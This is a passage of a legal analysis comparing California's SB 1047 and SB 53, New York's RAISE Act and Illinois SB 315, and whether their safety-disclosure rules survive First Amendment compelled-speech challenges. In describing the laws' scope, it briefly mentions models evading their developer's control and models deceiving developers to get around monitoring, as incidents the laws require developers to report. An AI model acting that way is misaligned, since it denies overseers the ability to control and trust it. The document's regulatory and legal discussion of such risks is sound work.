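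The speech objection is weakest when a model operates equipment itself. No one has to read the model's output for the harm to occur, so the reasoning in *Vartuli* and *Corley* about code that makes machines act fits well. A developer might argue that the exclusion for publicly available information applies, because an agent operates equipment by outputting text commands and those commands are in a public manual. A court would probably reject that argument, because the harm would come from what the equipment did and not from anyone learning the commands.

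The second version is therefore the most likely to decide a case, and the older precedents leave it the most open. The state would have a strong argument that the help was dangerous but a weak one that the developer had a guilty state of mind.

### What the public-information exclusion proves

A challenger could have argued that the exclusion for publicly available information made SB 1047 content-based. If two users got equally useful answers and caused equally terrible attacks, the developer could be liable for one answer and not the other, and a court could tell which only by reading both and comparing them with what was already public. Under *Reed*, the sign-code case, a law that draws this kind of distinction would normally face strict scrutiny.

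California's best reply is that the exclusion is about causation, because a model adds little to the danger when it provides information anyone could already find. The state would be measuring what the model contributed, regardless of the answer's topic or viewpoint. It could cite *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), which involved different rules for signs advertising something on the same site and signs advertising something elsewhere. Officials had to read a sign to know which rule applied, but the Supreme Court held that this alone did not make the rules content-based.

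That precedent applies only partly. The rule in *Austin* depended on where a sign stood in relation to what it advertised, and the sign's words did no harm. In a case about weapons advice, the harm would come from what the words enable someone to do. In *Holder*, the Court treated a ban on teaching specific skills as a regulation of what people say, and a court might well do the same here.

If strict scrutiny applied, SB 1047's exclusion for publicly available information would help California. Strict scrutiny requires a narrow law, and a state has trouble justifying limits on facts that everyone can already get. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), a newspaper had printed a rape victim's name from a report that the police had left in their press room. The Supreme Court threw out the damages award against the newspaper, partly because punishing someone for repeating public information does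 little to keep it private. SB 1047 avoided this problem by excluding such information. Removing the exclusion would not have made the bill content-neutral, because it would still have covered a model's precise instructions for a cyberattack. The bill would also then have covered instructions that anyone could find in a library.

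## How SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 differ from SB 1047, and why

Under SB 1047, a court might have had to decide whether a developer took enough care before releasing a model. The three later laws avoid that question. They require a large developer to publish and follow a written plan for managing catastrophic risk, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. None of them sets a standard for how safe a model must be or bans the release of a dangerous one.

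### Who has to comply

The later laws share most of their wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York and Illinois use the same two categories. SB 1047 used training cost instead of revenue, so it would have applied in full to a well-funded startup with no sales. Under the later laws, such a startup has only a few duties and does not face the main penalties, which apply only to large developers.

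Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies count as large developers. Akerman, a law firm that analysed the Illinois bill, puts the number at perhaps a dozen. New York's RAISE Act exempts academic research at the state's universities and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

All three laws concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. Like SB 1047, the laws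 exclude information that is already public.

SB 1047 required developers to guard against the "critical harms" it defined. In the later laws, the definition of catastrophic risk mostly determines what developers must assess and write about.

### What developers must publish

A large developer's frontier AI framework must cover ten topics. They include how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it weighs those safeguards when deciding whether to release the model, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The developer must describe its approach to each topic but may choose the approach. New York's version requires the developer to describe in detail how it "handles" these topics, while California's requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. Gluck suspects the change of verb will matter little in practice.

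The developer must also comply with its own framework, and the state can penalise it if it doesn't. Suppose a company's framework commits it to withhold any model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon until it has added certain safeguards. Releasing the model without them would break the law, even though the legislature didn't set that limit. The company could change its framework before releasing the model. If the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so the public may learn of the change only after the model's release.

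Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results of those assessments, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A developer can put all this in a system card, the technical document many companies already publish with a new model. SB 1047 did not require an equivalent public report.

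The laws let developers redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The published version must describe what kind of information is missing and why, as far as those concerns allow, and the developer must keep the full text for five years. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

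Illinois goes furthest. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, was the first state law to require independent annual audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits and the duty to publish a framework both start in January 2028. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies.

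The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its published commitments and the law's other transparency rules, but does not certify that a model is safe to release. The auditor also explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

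### What developers must tell the state

All three laws require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, whereas SB 1047 would have required a report if the theft raised the risk of a critical harm. Developers must also report any harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, and any loss of control over a model that results in death or injury. They must report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is harmed, when the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

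California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours after they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours, but counts only from when the developer has enough information for a reasonable belief. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

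Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. California lets the developer set another reasonable schedule, but in New York and Illinois the state agency must agree to it. These summaries are confidential and, like the incident reports, exempt from public records requests.

California and Illinois protect employees who work on these risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel for such warnings. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

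SB 53 caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed up to $50 million for a first violation that caused harm. It would also have let the Attorney General ask a court to stop a release, but SB 53's enforcement section provides only for money penalties.

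In the comparison below, the New York column gives the law as amended in 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations; most duties also need $500 million in revenue | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
| Ban on risky release | Yes | No | No | No |
| Filing needed before release | No | No | Yes | Yes, from 2027 |
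| Published safety document | Protocol | Framework | Framework | Framework, from 2028 |
| Public report at release | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Confidential summaries of internal risks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | Yearly, from 2026 | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
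| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The release ban that New York dropped

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much closer to SB 1047. An earlier chart by Gluck shows that it barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required developers to build in appropriate safeguards and record their tests. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

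The June bill was more lenient than SB 1047 about misuse by other people. If someone used a model to cause a disaster, the harm counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it.

In New York, a governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will later pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with the wording of SB 53, according to two people who had seen the draft (Lapowsky, *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*). The final deal kept SB 53 as its base, with a handful of changes to strengthen it, according to City & State (2025).

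The legislature put the deal into the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. It repeals the June text and replaces it with a new article. The new article omits the ban on deployment, which was the only direct limit on releasing dangerous models in any of the three laws. None of its duties depends on whether a model is too dangerous to release.

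Because the RAISE Act was amended months after it was signed, some accounts mix its old and new terms. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives the new penalties of $1 million and $3 million but keeps the June bill's threshold of $100 million in computing costs. It also lists an independent audit, which legislators had removed in an earlier amendment, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The text of S. 8828 did not restore the audit.

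New York added a different condition on release. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Illinois adopted a similar rule, which takes effect in January 2027 and carries a penalty of $1,000 for each day a statement is missing.

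A developer who regards weights as speech could object that it has to register and pay before it publishes. This objection would be much weaker than the one to SB 1047, because the listed information doesn't concern what the model can do. Unlike the export rules in *Bernstein*, neither state's law expressly lets officials reject a complete filing. In *Cox v. New Hampshire* (1941), the Supreme Court upheld a parade licence whose fee covered the cost of administering the licensing law and keeping order. A challenger might have a stronger objection to the clause in both states' laws that lets the agency decide what other information the statement must contain.

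### What the lawmakers gave as their reasons

Shortly before Pritzker signed SB 315, Akerman wrote that its drafters "appear to have written the bill with an eye toward surviving First Amendment scrutiny". The firm did not quote a drafter. It inferred this from the bill's narrow definition of catastrophic risk and its focus on facts about developers' own procedures. No sponsor or governor is known to have publicly given free speech as a reason for the design of any of the three laws, and they gave other reasons.

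Newsom made arguments about evidence and good regulation when he vetoed SB 1047. He objected that a law aimed only at large models could give false reassurance, and the Future of Privacy Forum reports that he wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". According to the Forum, that demand led to the working group on frontier models, whose June 2025 report emphasised whistleblower protections and alignment with leading safety practices.

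The legislature explained SB 53 in similar terms. In its findings, it credited the working group with recommending sound principles and said that greater transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust. It noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some did not report enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. It also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies.

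In its findings, the legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", and New York's legislature used almost the same words. The phrase resembles *Zauderer*'s requirement that a compelled disclosure be factual, but it may not have been written with a speech challenge in mind. The same sentence gives the purpose of the reporting as timely and accurate information for the government and the public, and "objective" is an ordinary word to use for that.

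Hochul explained her changes in a signing memo. In the passage DWT reproduces, she said she had agreed with the legislature to require published frameworks with standardised criteria "to promote transparency", along with incident reports and a new office to receive them. She gave no reason there for dropping the deployment ban.

Pritzker presented the law as making Illinois a "national leader in setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth", as quoted in JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, was more reluctant, as he thought Congress should regulate catastrophic risks and that states had stepped in because it had not. According to Akerman, he also hoped laws like his would make federal legislation more likely.

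### Explanations other than free speech

Industry opposition explains much of the change in California. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the most controversial provisions of SB 1047 that the legislature left out of SB 53: the shutdown requirement, the requirements that applied before training, the annual audits, the 72-hour deadline and the penalties tied to computing cost. The list omits the ban on release, the provision most vulnerable to the First Amendment objection.

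City & State reports that SB 53 became law only after significant changes "at the behest of the wealthy and powerful AI developers". The bill's supporters had not obviously changed their minds about safety duties. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* lists three sponsors for SB 53, two of which, Economic Security California Action and Encode, had also sponsored SB 1047. The two groups probably accepted a weaker bill because they thought Newsom would sign it.

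Cost is also part of the explanation, because a company that already publishes a framework and a system card can meet much of SB 53 with those documents. Brookings notes that Anthropic endorsed the final bill, whose requirements largely matched the company's existing practices.

New York probably made its changes to match California, since Hochul started from California's text. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) quotes a statement that the law creates a "unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the law because it matched California's, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. If New York had kept its own ban on release, a developer could have complied with California's law and still been unable to deploy a model in New York.

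A legislature that doesn't know which tests reliably detect a dangerous model may also prefer to make companies disclose their tests before it prescribes any. Brookings describes SB 53 as an attempt to gather evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that lawmakers should start with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

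### Features that would help in court

Several of the drafters' choices would help a state defend these laws, whether or not the drafters intended that. The most helpful is that none of the laws bans releasing a model. Because a developer may publish its weights, subject only to a filing in New York and Illinois, it cannot complain of a prior restraint on them. The laws also do not regulate what a model may say.

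The rule that a developer must follow its own framework is also easier to defend than a limit set by the state. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two newspapers promised a source confidentiality but named him, and he lost his job. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect the papers from his claim, partly because they had restricted themselves. A state could argue that a developer's promises about release are also self-imposed. The comparison is imperfect because the newspapers made their promise voluntarily, while these laws require a framework, although the developer chooses what to promise in it.

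Confidentiality would also help in a speech case, because a company has less reason to complain that the state is making it deliver a public message when only officials read its report. But the California legislature adopted it for security, saying that incident reports and internal risk assessments might contain information that, if made public, could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

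Akerman identifies one provision that legislators may have drafted with litigation in mind. Illinois lets a developer comply with designated federal standards instead of the state's own, provided those standards also require independent audits. This could help Illinois argue that it is not burdening interstate trade, but it would do little against a speech claim. The objections in the firm's account also concern audits rather than speech. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, TechNet and Chamber of Progress complained that the state would rely on auditors with no established standards, and Chamber of Progress feared that companies would have to expose sensitive systems to the auditors.

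Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as modelled substantially on the California and New York laws. Most of the features that Akerman credits to the Illinois drafters came from SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, before xAI sued Colorado over its AI law on First Amendment grounds. Because of that suit, the Illinois drafters almost certainly knew about the First Amendment objection in 2026, but their main addition was the audit, which increased what developers have to publish.

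That addition is part of a wider pattern that is hard to reconcile with a plan to avoid speech challenges. The later laws removed limits on releasing models but required developers to write more. SB 53 required public reports at release, which SB 1047 had not. California's lawyers had good reason to expect a challenge to such requirements. In September 2024, a few weeks before Newsom's veto, the Ninth Circuit had found that a state law forcing social media companies to report their policies on subjects such as hate speech probably violated the First Amendment. Lawmakers who mainly wanted to avoid such a ruling could have required developers to submit their frameworks to the state confidentially.

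The timing in New York offers some circumstantial support for a constitutional motive. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, and it raised the First Amendment as one ground for challenging them. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that day that Hochul's rewrite was already circulating, though the president's plans were widely known by then. But the rewrite made the act more exposed to the compelled-speech challenge DWT expected from the federal government, because the amended law requires a public report when a developer releases a model and the June bill did not.

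## Whether mandatory safety disclosures are compelled speech

Experts disagree about whether AI models could help cause a catastrophe, so a company that publishes its assessment of the risk under the later laws takes a position in that dispute. Objectors can argue that such an assessment is not "purely factual and uncontroversial", as *Zauderer* requires. They can also argue that a frontier AI framework isn't commercial speech, because it doesn't offer to sell anything. A court that accepted only the first argument would drop the lenient *Zauderer* test and probably apply intermediate scrutiny. If it accepted the second, it would apply strict scrutiny, and the state would probably lose.

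Business groups have made a similar argument against California's climate reporting laws. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which litigates for free enterprise, told the Ninth Circuit that those laws make companies "parrot the State's views on climate change or explain their disagreement". A developer that considers AI catastrophe far-fetched could likewise object to having to publish a plan for preventing one.

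### The decisions behind the objection

The main Supreme Court precedent is *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*), decided in 2018. California had required clinics that discourage abortion to display notices. Licensed clinics had to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, and give a telephone number. Unlicensed clinics had to say they had no medical licence. The Court held, by five votes to four, that both requirements probably violated the First Amendment.

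In *NIFLA v. Becerra*, the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to the licensed clinics because their notice described the state's services instead of their own, and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". California had shown no real need for the notice required of unlicensed clinics, which would have made a clinic add 29 words, in up to 13 languages, to a billboard that said only "Choose Life". But the Court also said it did not question long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products, so both supporters and opponents of AI disclosure laws cite the case.

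In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to reports required by AB 587, a California law that made large social media companies report to the state twice a year on how they moderated posts. The companies had to write these reports themselves, so the reports are closer to a frontier AI framework than a notice on a clinic wall is. Each company had to say whether and how it defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and give figures for the posts flagged in each category. In *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2024), law professor Eric Goldman counted at least 161 required disclosures.

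The trial judge had upheld the reporting requirement under *Zauderer*. The appeals court reversed because the law made a company "recast its content-moderation practices in language prescribed by the State", according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* (2024). The court accepted that a company's existing terms of service might be commercial speech, but thought its opinions about those terms and its reasons for them were not. A company could have reported that it did not define hate speech, but the court thought declining to define it also revealed an opinion. By the same reasoning, a framework law might still be unconstitutional even if it left a developer free to write that it considers catastrophic risk negligible.

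Less than three weeks earlier, the same three judges had decided *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024). California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required an online business to write a report on every service children were likely to use. The business had to identify any risk that its handling of data would harm children and plan how to reduce it. The reports were confidential, but the court still applied strict scrutiny. It held that the law made businesses give opinions about harm to children and turned the businesses into "censors for the State". AEI welcomed the ruling and objected that the reports demanded "highly subjective opinions" about harmful messages.

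These reports resemble the documents that frontier developers must write, since in both a company examines its product, says what could go wrong and describes its precautions. But the harm at issue in *NetChoice* came from what children might read or watch, and reducing it would often have required a business to hide or remove speech. Some of the risks in the frontier laws, such as a model carrying out a cyberattack, don't depend on anyone reading anything.

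In March 2026, the Ninth Circuit gave California a partial win in the same case by vacating most of a second, broader injunction against the children's law. *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (Johnson, 2026) describes the ruling as based on which businesses the law covered, age estimation and vague terms. On that account, the ruling gives states little help in defending compelled reports. Johnson advises Common Sense Media, which supported California in the case.

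Objectors use the cancer-warning cases to show that a disclosure can be controversial without being political. Under Proposition 65, a 1986 ballot measure, California businesses must warn people before exposing them to chemicals on a state list. The list includes acrylamide, which forms when people fry or bake starchy foods such as potatoes. In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Council for Education and Research on Toxics* (2022), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order barring new lawsuits to enforce the acrylamide warning on food. Shoppers would have taken the warning to mean that acrylamide in food was known to cause cancer in people, which scientists had not established.

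*National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023) concerned glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup. The World Health Organization's cancer research agency had classified it as probably carcinogenic, but the US Environmental Protection Agency and other regulators disagreed. California proposed a warning that mentioned the disagreement. The Ninth Circuit voted 2–1 to reject even that version because it still conveyed that glyphosate was dangerous.

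Experts are at least as divided over catastrophic AI risk as they are over glyphosate, so a state that made developers print a warning about it would have trouble calling the warning uncontroversial. But the court still treated the glyphosate warning as commercial speech and struck it down under intermediate scrutiny. Scientific controversy alone therefore rules out review under *Zauderer* without triggering strict scrutiny.

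### The case for treating the reports as ordinary disclosure

Defenders of the laws can answer that a developer's framework describes its own procedures in its own words, and may say that the developer thinks a particular danger is remote. The clinics in *NIFLA* and the sellers of weedkiller, by contrast, had to print the state's words or something close to them. Customers, investors and the public can use the developer's description to judge the company and its models.

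Governments routinely require disclosures of this kind. Charities report their finances to the tax authorities, public companies explain executives' pay to the Securities and Exchange Commission, makers of medical devices report injuries to the Food and Drug Administration, and food manufacturers print nutrition labels. In *Pharmaceutical Care Management Association v. Rowe* (2005), the First Circuit upheld a Maine law that required companies managing drug benefits to disclose conflicts of interest. Two of the three judges wrote that there were thousands of such rules and called it a mistake to think they all needed extensive First Amendment analysis.

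Securities law looks like the best comparison, because it requires public companies to describe the main risks to their business, which takes judgment about the future. But a court might not accept similar requirements in other fields. According to Mondaq's *District Court Rejects First Amendment Challenge To California Climate Disclosure Requirements*, Judge Otis Wright, the trial judge in the climate case, refused to treat California's climate disclosure laws as an extension of securities regulation because they also covered private companies. The frontier AI laws cover private companies too.

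States defending product-safety disclosures can cite *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019). Berkeley required phone shops to tell customers that carrying a connected phone in a pocket or bra might expose them to more radio-frequency radiation than federal guidelines allow. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, said the notice misled people into thinking that phones were dangerous. The Ninth Circuit refused to block the notice, and refused again, 2–1, after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider the case in light of *NIFLA*.

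The majority applied *Zauderer*. It found that the notice was literally true and that federal regulators already required manufacturers to give users similar information. The notice also did not make shops "take sides in a heated political controversy", a phrase that Sokhansanj and Arnold quote to show how narrowly the panel read *NIFLA*. The majority considered the scientific dispute about phone radiation irrelevant because the notice described the guidelines and did not address whether phones cause disease.

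### The drug-price and climate rulings

A Ninth Circuit panel heard xAI's appeal over California's training-data law on 18 November 2026. Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges cited two recent rulings. These were *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, an August 2025 ruling on drug prices, and *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a ruling on climate change issued nine days before the argument. Atkins describes both as upholding disclosure laws, but *Sanchez* upheld only part of one law.

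The Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) concerned an Oregon law on expensive drugs. If a drug costs at least $100 for a month's supply or a shorter course of treatment, and its price rises by 10 percent or more in a year, the manufacturer must report to a state department its costs, sales and profits, and the factors that contributed to the increase. The department publishes the reports, except for trade secrets. PhRMA, the drug makers' association, argued that explaining a price means giving an opinion. The trial judge thought the subject too controversial for *Zauderer* and ruled that the law failed intermediate scrutiny.

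The appeals court reversed that ruling, though one judge dissented on the speech claim. Judge Lucy Koh reasoned that the reports were commercial speech because they gave buyers economic information about particular drugs. A company that lists the factors behind a price increase is stating a historical fact, and it can add whatever it likes about taxes, regulation or research. Oregon's lawyer had said that "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return" would be enough of an answer.

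The law then passed intermediate scrutiny. Oregon had a substantial interest in giving buyers some of the information that manufacturers already had, particularly because the state itself buys so many drugs. The trial judge had looked for proof that the reports would reduce prices, but Oregon had never claimed they would. Because the law passed intermediate scrutiny, the court did not decide whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test applied. Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part. He accepted the duties to report list prices and sales revenue, but thought a company's reasons for its prices were noncommercial speech and that the duty to report them failed strict scrutiny.

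*Sanchez* concerned two California climate disclosure laws from 2023, SB 253 and SB 261. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) notes that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, also wrote SB 253. That law covers companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, about 1,971 of them by the court's estimate. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that these companies must report emissions from sources they own or control (Scope 1) and from the energy they buy (Scope 2). Reporting of other emissions up and down the supply chain, such as those of suppliers and customers (Scope 3), is due to start in 2027. SB 261 required companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change and their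 response to those risks.

On 9 November 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel let the Scope 1 and 2 reports go ahead while the case continued. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's majority opinion classed them as commercial speech because they give facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). She compared them to "product warnings in capital markets" and noted that companies did not have to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. The majority found that the reporting requirement probably satisfied intermediate scrutiny, partly because studies had linked similar reporting to a 7 to 8 percent fall in emissions. As in *Stolfi*, the court did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied.

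The majority found the Scope 3 duty and the whole of SB 261 probably unconstitutional. Scope 3 reports describe what independent third parties do, so the majority treated them as noncommercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. According to the National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026), the duty failed because the reports were too remotely connected to investment decisions and nothing in the record showed that they reduced emissions. SB 261 also failed strict scrutiny. It required companies to give subjective, forward-looking judgments on a politically contested issue, and California could have encouraged voluntary reports instead.

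Judge Mark Bennett, who had sat on the panels in *X Corp.* and *NetChoice*, would have blocked all of SB 253. According to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*, he believed that emissions figures don't become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful.

*Sanchez* helps objectors more than Atkins's description suggests. SB 261 followed an international template covering governance, strategy, risk management and targets, and much of a frontier AI framework covers similar topics. A state would reply that SB 261 required companies to report how the climate might hurt them, while a framework describes what a company's own product can do and how the company tests it, which is closer to reporting Scope 1 emissions. This reply is weaker for misuse, because the harm a model causes depends partly on strangers who use it, much as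 a company's Scope 3 emissions depend on other businesses.

### What counts as commercial speech

Courts usually define commercial speech as speech that does no more than propose a transaction. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), which concerned pamphlets mailed by a condom maker, the Supreme Court also asked whether the speech was an advertisement, whether it referred to a particular product and whether the speaker had an economic motive. These factors are a poor fit for a report that a company writes only because the law requires it.

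At the *Sanchez* argument, the Chamber of Commerce wanted judges to keep close to that definition. According to Mondaq's *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument*, it said that lawful compelled disclosures usually appear in advertisements, on labels or at the point of sale. California replied that investing is a transaction too, and that investors, lenders and insurers use the reports to price risk. In *Stolfi*, Koh pointed out that under the narrow view, a drug maker forced to explain its prices in every television advertisement would, oddly, get less protection than one forced to explain them once a year in a government filing, even though the advertisements would burden it more.

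In a frontier AI case, objectors could add that the people at risk are not the customers. A business choosing a model to draft contracts usually won't compare developers' safeguards against bioweapons, and the victims of an attack may never have bought anything from the developer. But greenhouse gases also mostly harm outsiders, and in *Sanchez* investors' interest in Scope 1 and 2 figures was enough. An AI developer's investors would likewise want to know about a danger that could bring ruinous lawsuits.

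States could also cite *Environmental Defense Center v. EPA* (2003), in which the Ninth Circuit relied on *Zauderer* to uphold a rule requiring storm-sewer operators to teach the public about the dangers of dumping waste. The operators weren't selling anything to the people they had to teach, though the court stressed that they took part in a market.

The Ninth Circuit has therefore extended the commercial speech category well beyond advertising, but Bennett identified a weakness in the investor theory. Almost any fact about a large company might interest an investor. If that were enough, hardly any corporate speech would fall outside the category, so the majority had to add that the facts must concern the company's own operations.

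### Whether *Zauderer* reaches beyond deception

The Supreme Court has upheld disclosure requirements under *Zauderer* only where they corrected misleading advertising. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that limiting the test to such cases is still a minority view. If courts adopted that view, *Zauderer* could not protect the frontier AI laws, because nobody claims that those laws only correct misleading advertising.

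The Ninth Circuit has rejected the narrow reading of *Zauderer*, which limits it to disclosures that prevent deception. In *American Beverage Association v. San Francisco* (2019), an eleven-judge panel applied *Zauderer* to a health warning on advertisements for sugary drinks. The city still lost because the court found it unduly burdensome to make the warning fill 20 percent of each advertisement. New York is in the Second Circuit, which also read *Zauderer* broadly in *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001). It upheld Vermont's labeling requirement for lamps containing mercury, even though the requirement's purpose was to keep mercury out of the environment.

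Other courts have limited *Zauderer* according to where the disclosure appears. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington used it to uphold country-of-origin labels on meat. A year later, in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the same court refused to apply it outside advertising and product labels. The court struck down a requirement that companies disclose which of their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", meaning free of minerals that fund war in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Under that limit, *Zauderer* would not cover a safety framework on a company's website, which is neither an advertisement nor a label.

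The Fifth Circuit, by contrast, applied *Zauderer* in 2023 to an SEC rule requiring companies to explain why they buy back their own shares. It later vacated the rule on other grounds. The decision helps states because the court treated a company's reasons as facts it could report, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Stolfi*.

In *Stolfi* and *Sanchez*, the judges avoided the dispute over *Zauderer* by upholding the reporting requirements under intermediate scrutiny. A state that relies on intermediate scrutiny avoids that argument too, but it needs better evidence. No state can produce figures like those in *Sanchez* for catastrophes that have not happened. A state would do better to argue, as Oregon did, that outsiders know far less than the company does and need the information to make decisions. It would have to name those decisions, because courts generally do not accept consumers' curiosity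 as sufficient reason to compel disclosure.

### What makes a fact controversial

A statement about a controversial subject can itself be undisputed. People argue about climate policy, but a company's emissions can be measured. In *CTIA*, *Stolfi* and the Scope 1 and 2 part of *Sanchez*, judges looked mainly at the required statement and gave much less weight to the political sensitivity of its subject. A developer that writes "we test our models for help with biological weapons" is reporting something it does, and a reader can accept that statement while thinking the tests are pointless.

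Objectors would reply that the frontier laws set the terms in which developers must describe their practices. The state defines catastrophic risk and makes companies organise their account around it, much as AB 587 made social media companies organise theirs around hate speech and misinformation. In *Stolfi*, Koh answered a similar complaint with the example of nutrition labels. Shoppers know that the government chose to list sugar and fat, so they don't take the choice as the manufacturer's opinion.

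The definition of hate speech is politically contested, whereas nobody disputes that an attack killing more than 50 people is a catastrophe. The dispute about AI is over how likely such an attack is. A law is therefore easiest to defend when it requires developers to disclose what they test and do, and hardest when it requires them to disclose what they expect to happen.

Requiring developers to disclose their judgments carries a particular legal risk for Illinois. In *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006), the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, struck down a state law that required shops to put an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games. The court held that the sticker communicated a subjective and controversial opinion, and applied strict scrutiny. Shops had to use the state's definition of "sexually explicit" to decide which games needed the sticker, much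 as developers have to apply the state's definition of "catastrophic risk."

Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may, without saying so, be warier of disclosures that imply a product is harmful than of those that tell users how it works. A catastrophic risk assessment is hard to classify because it explains how a company examines its model and may also tell the public that the model is dangerous.

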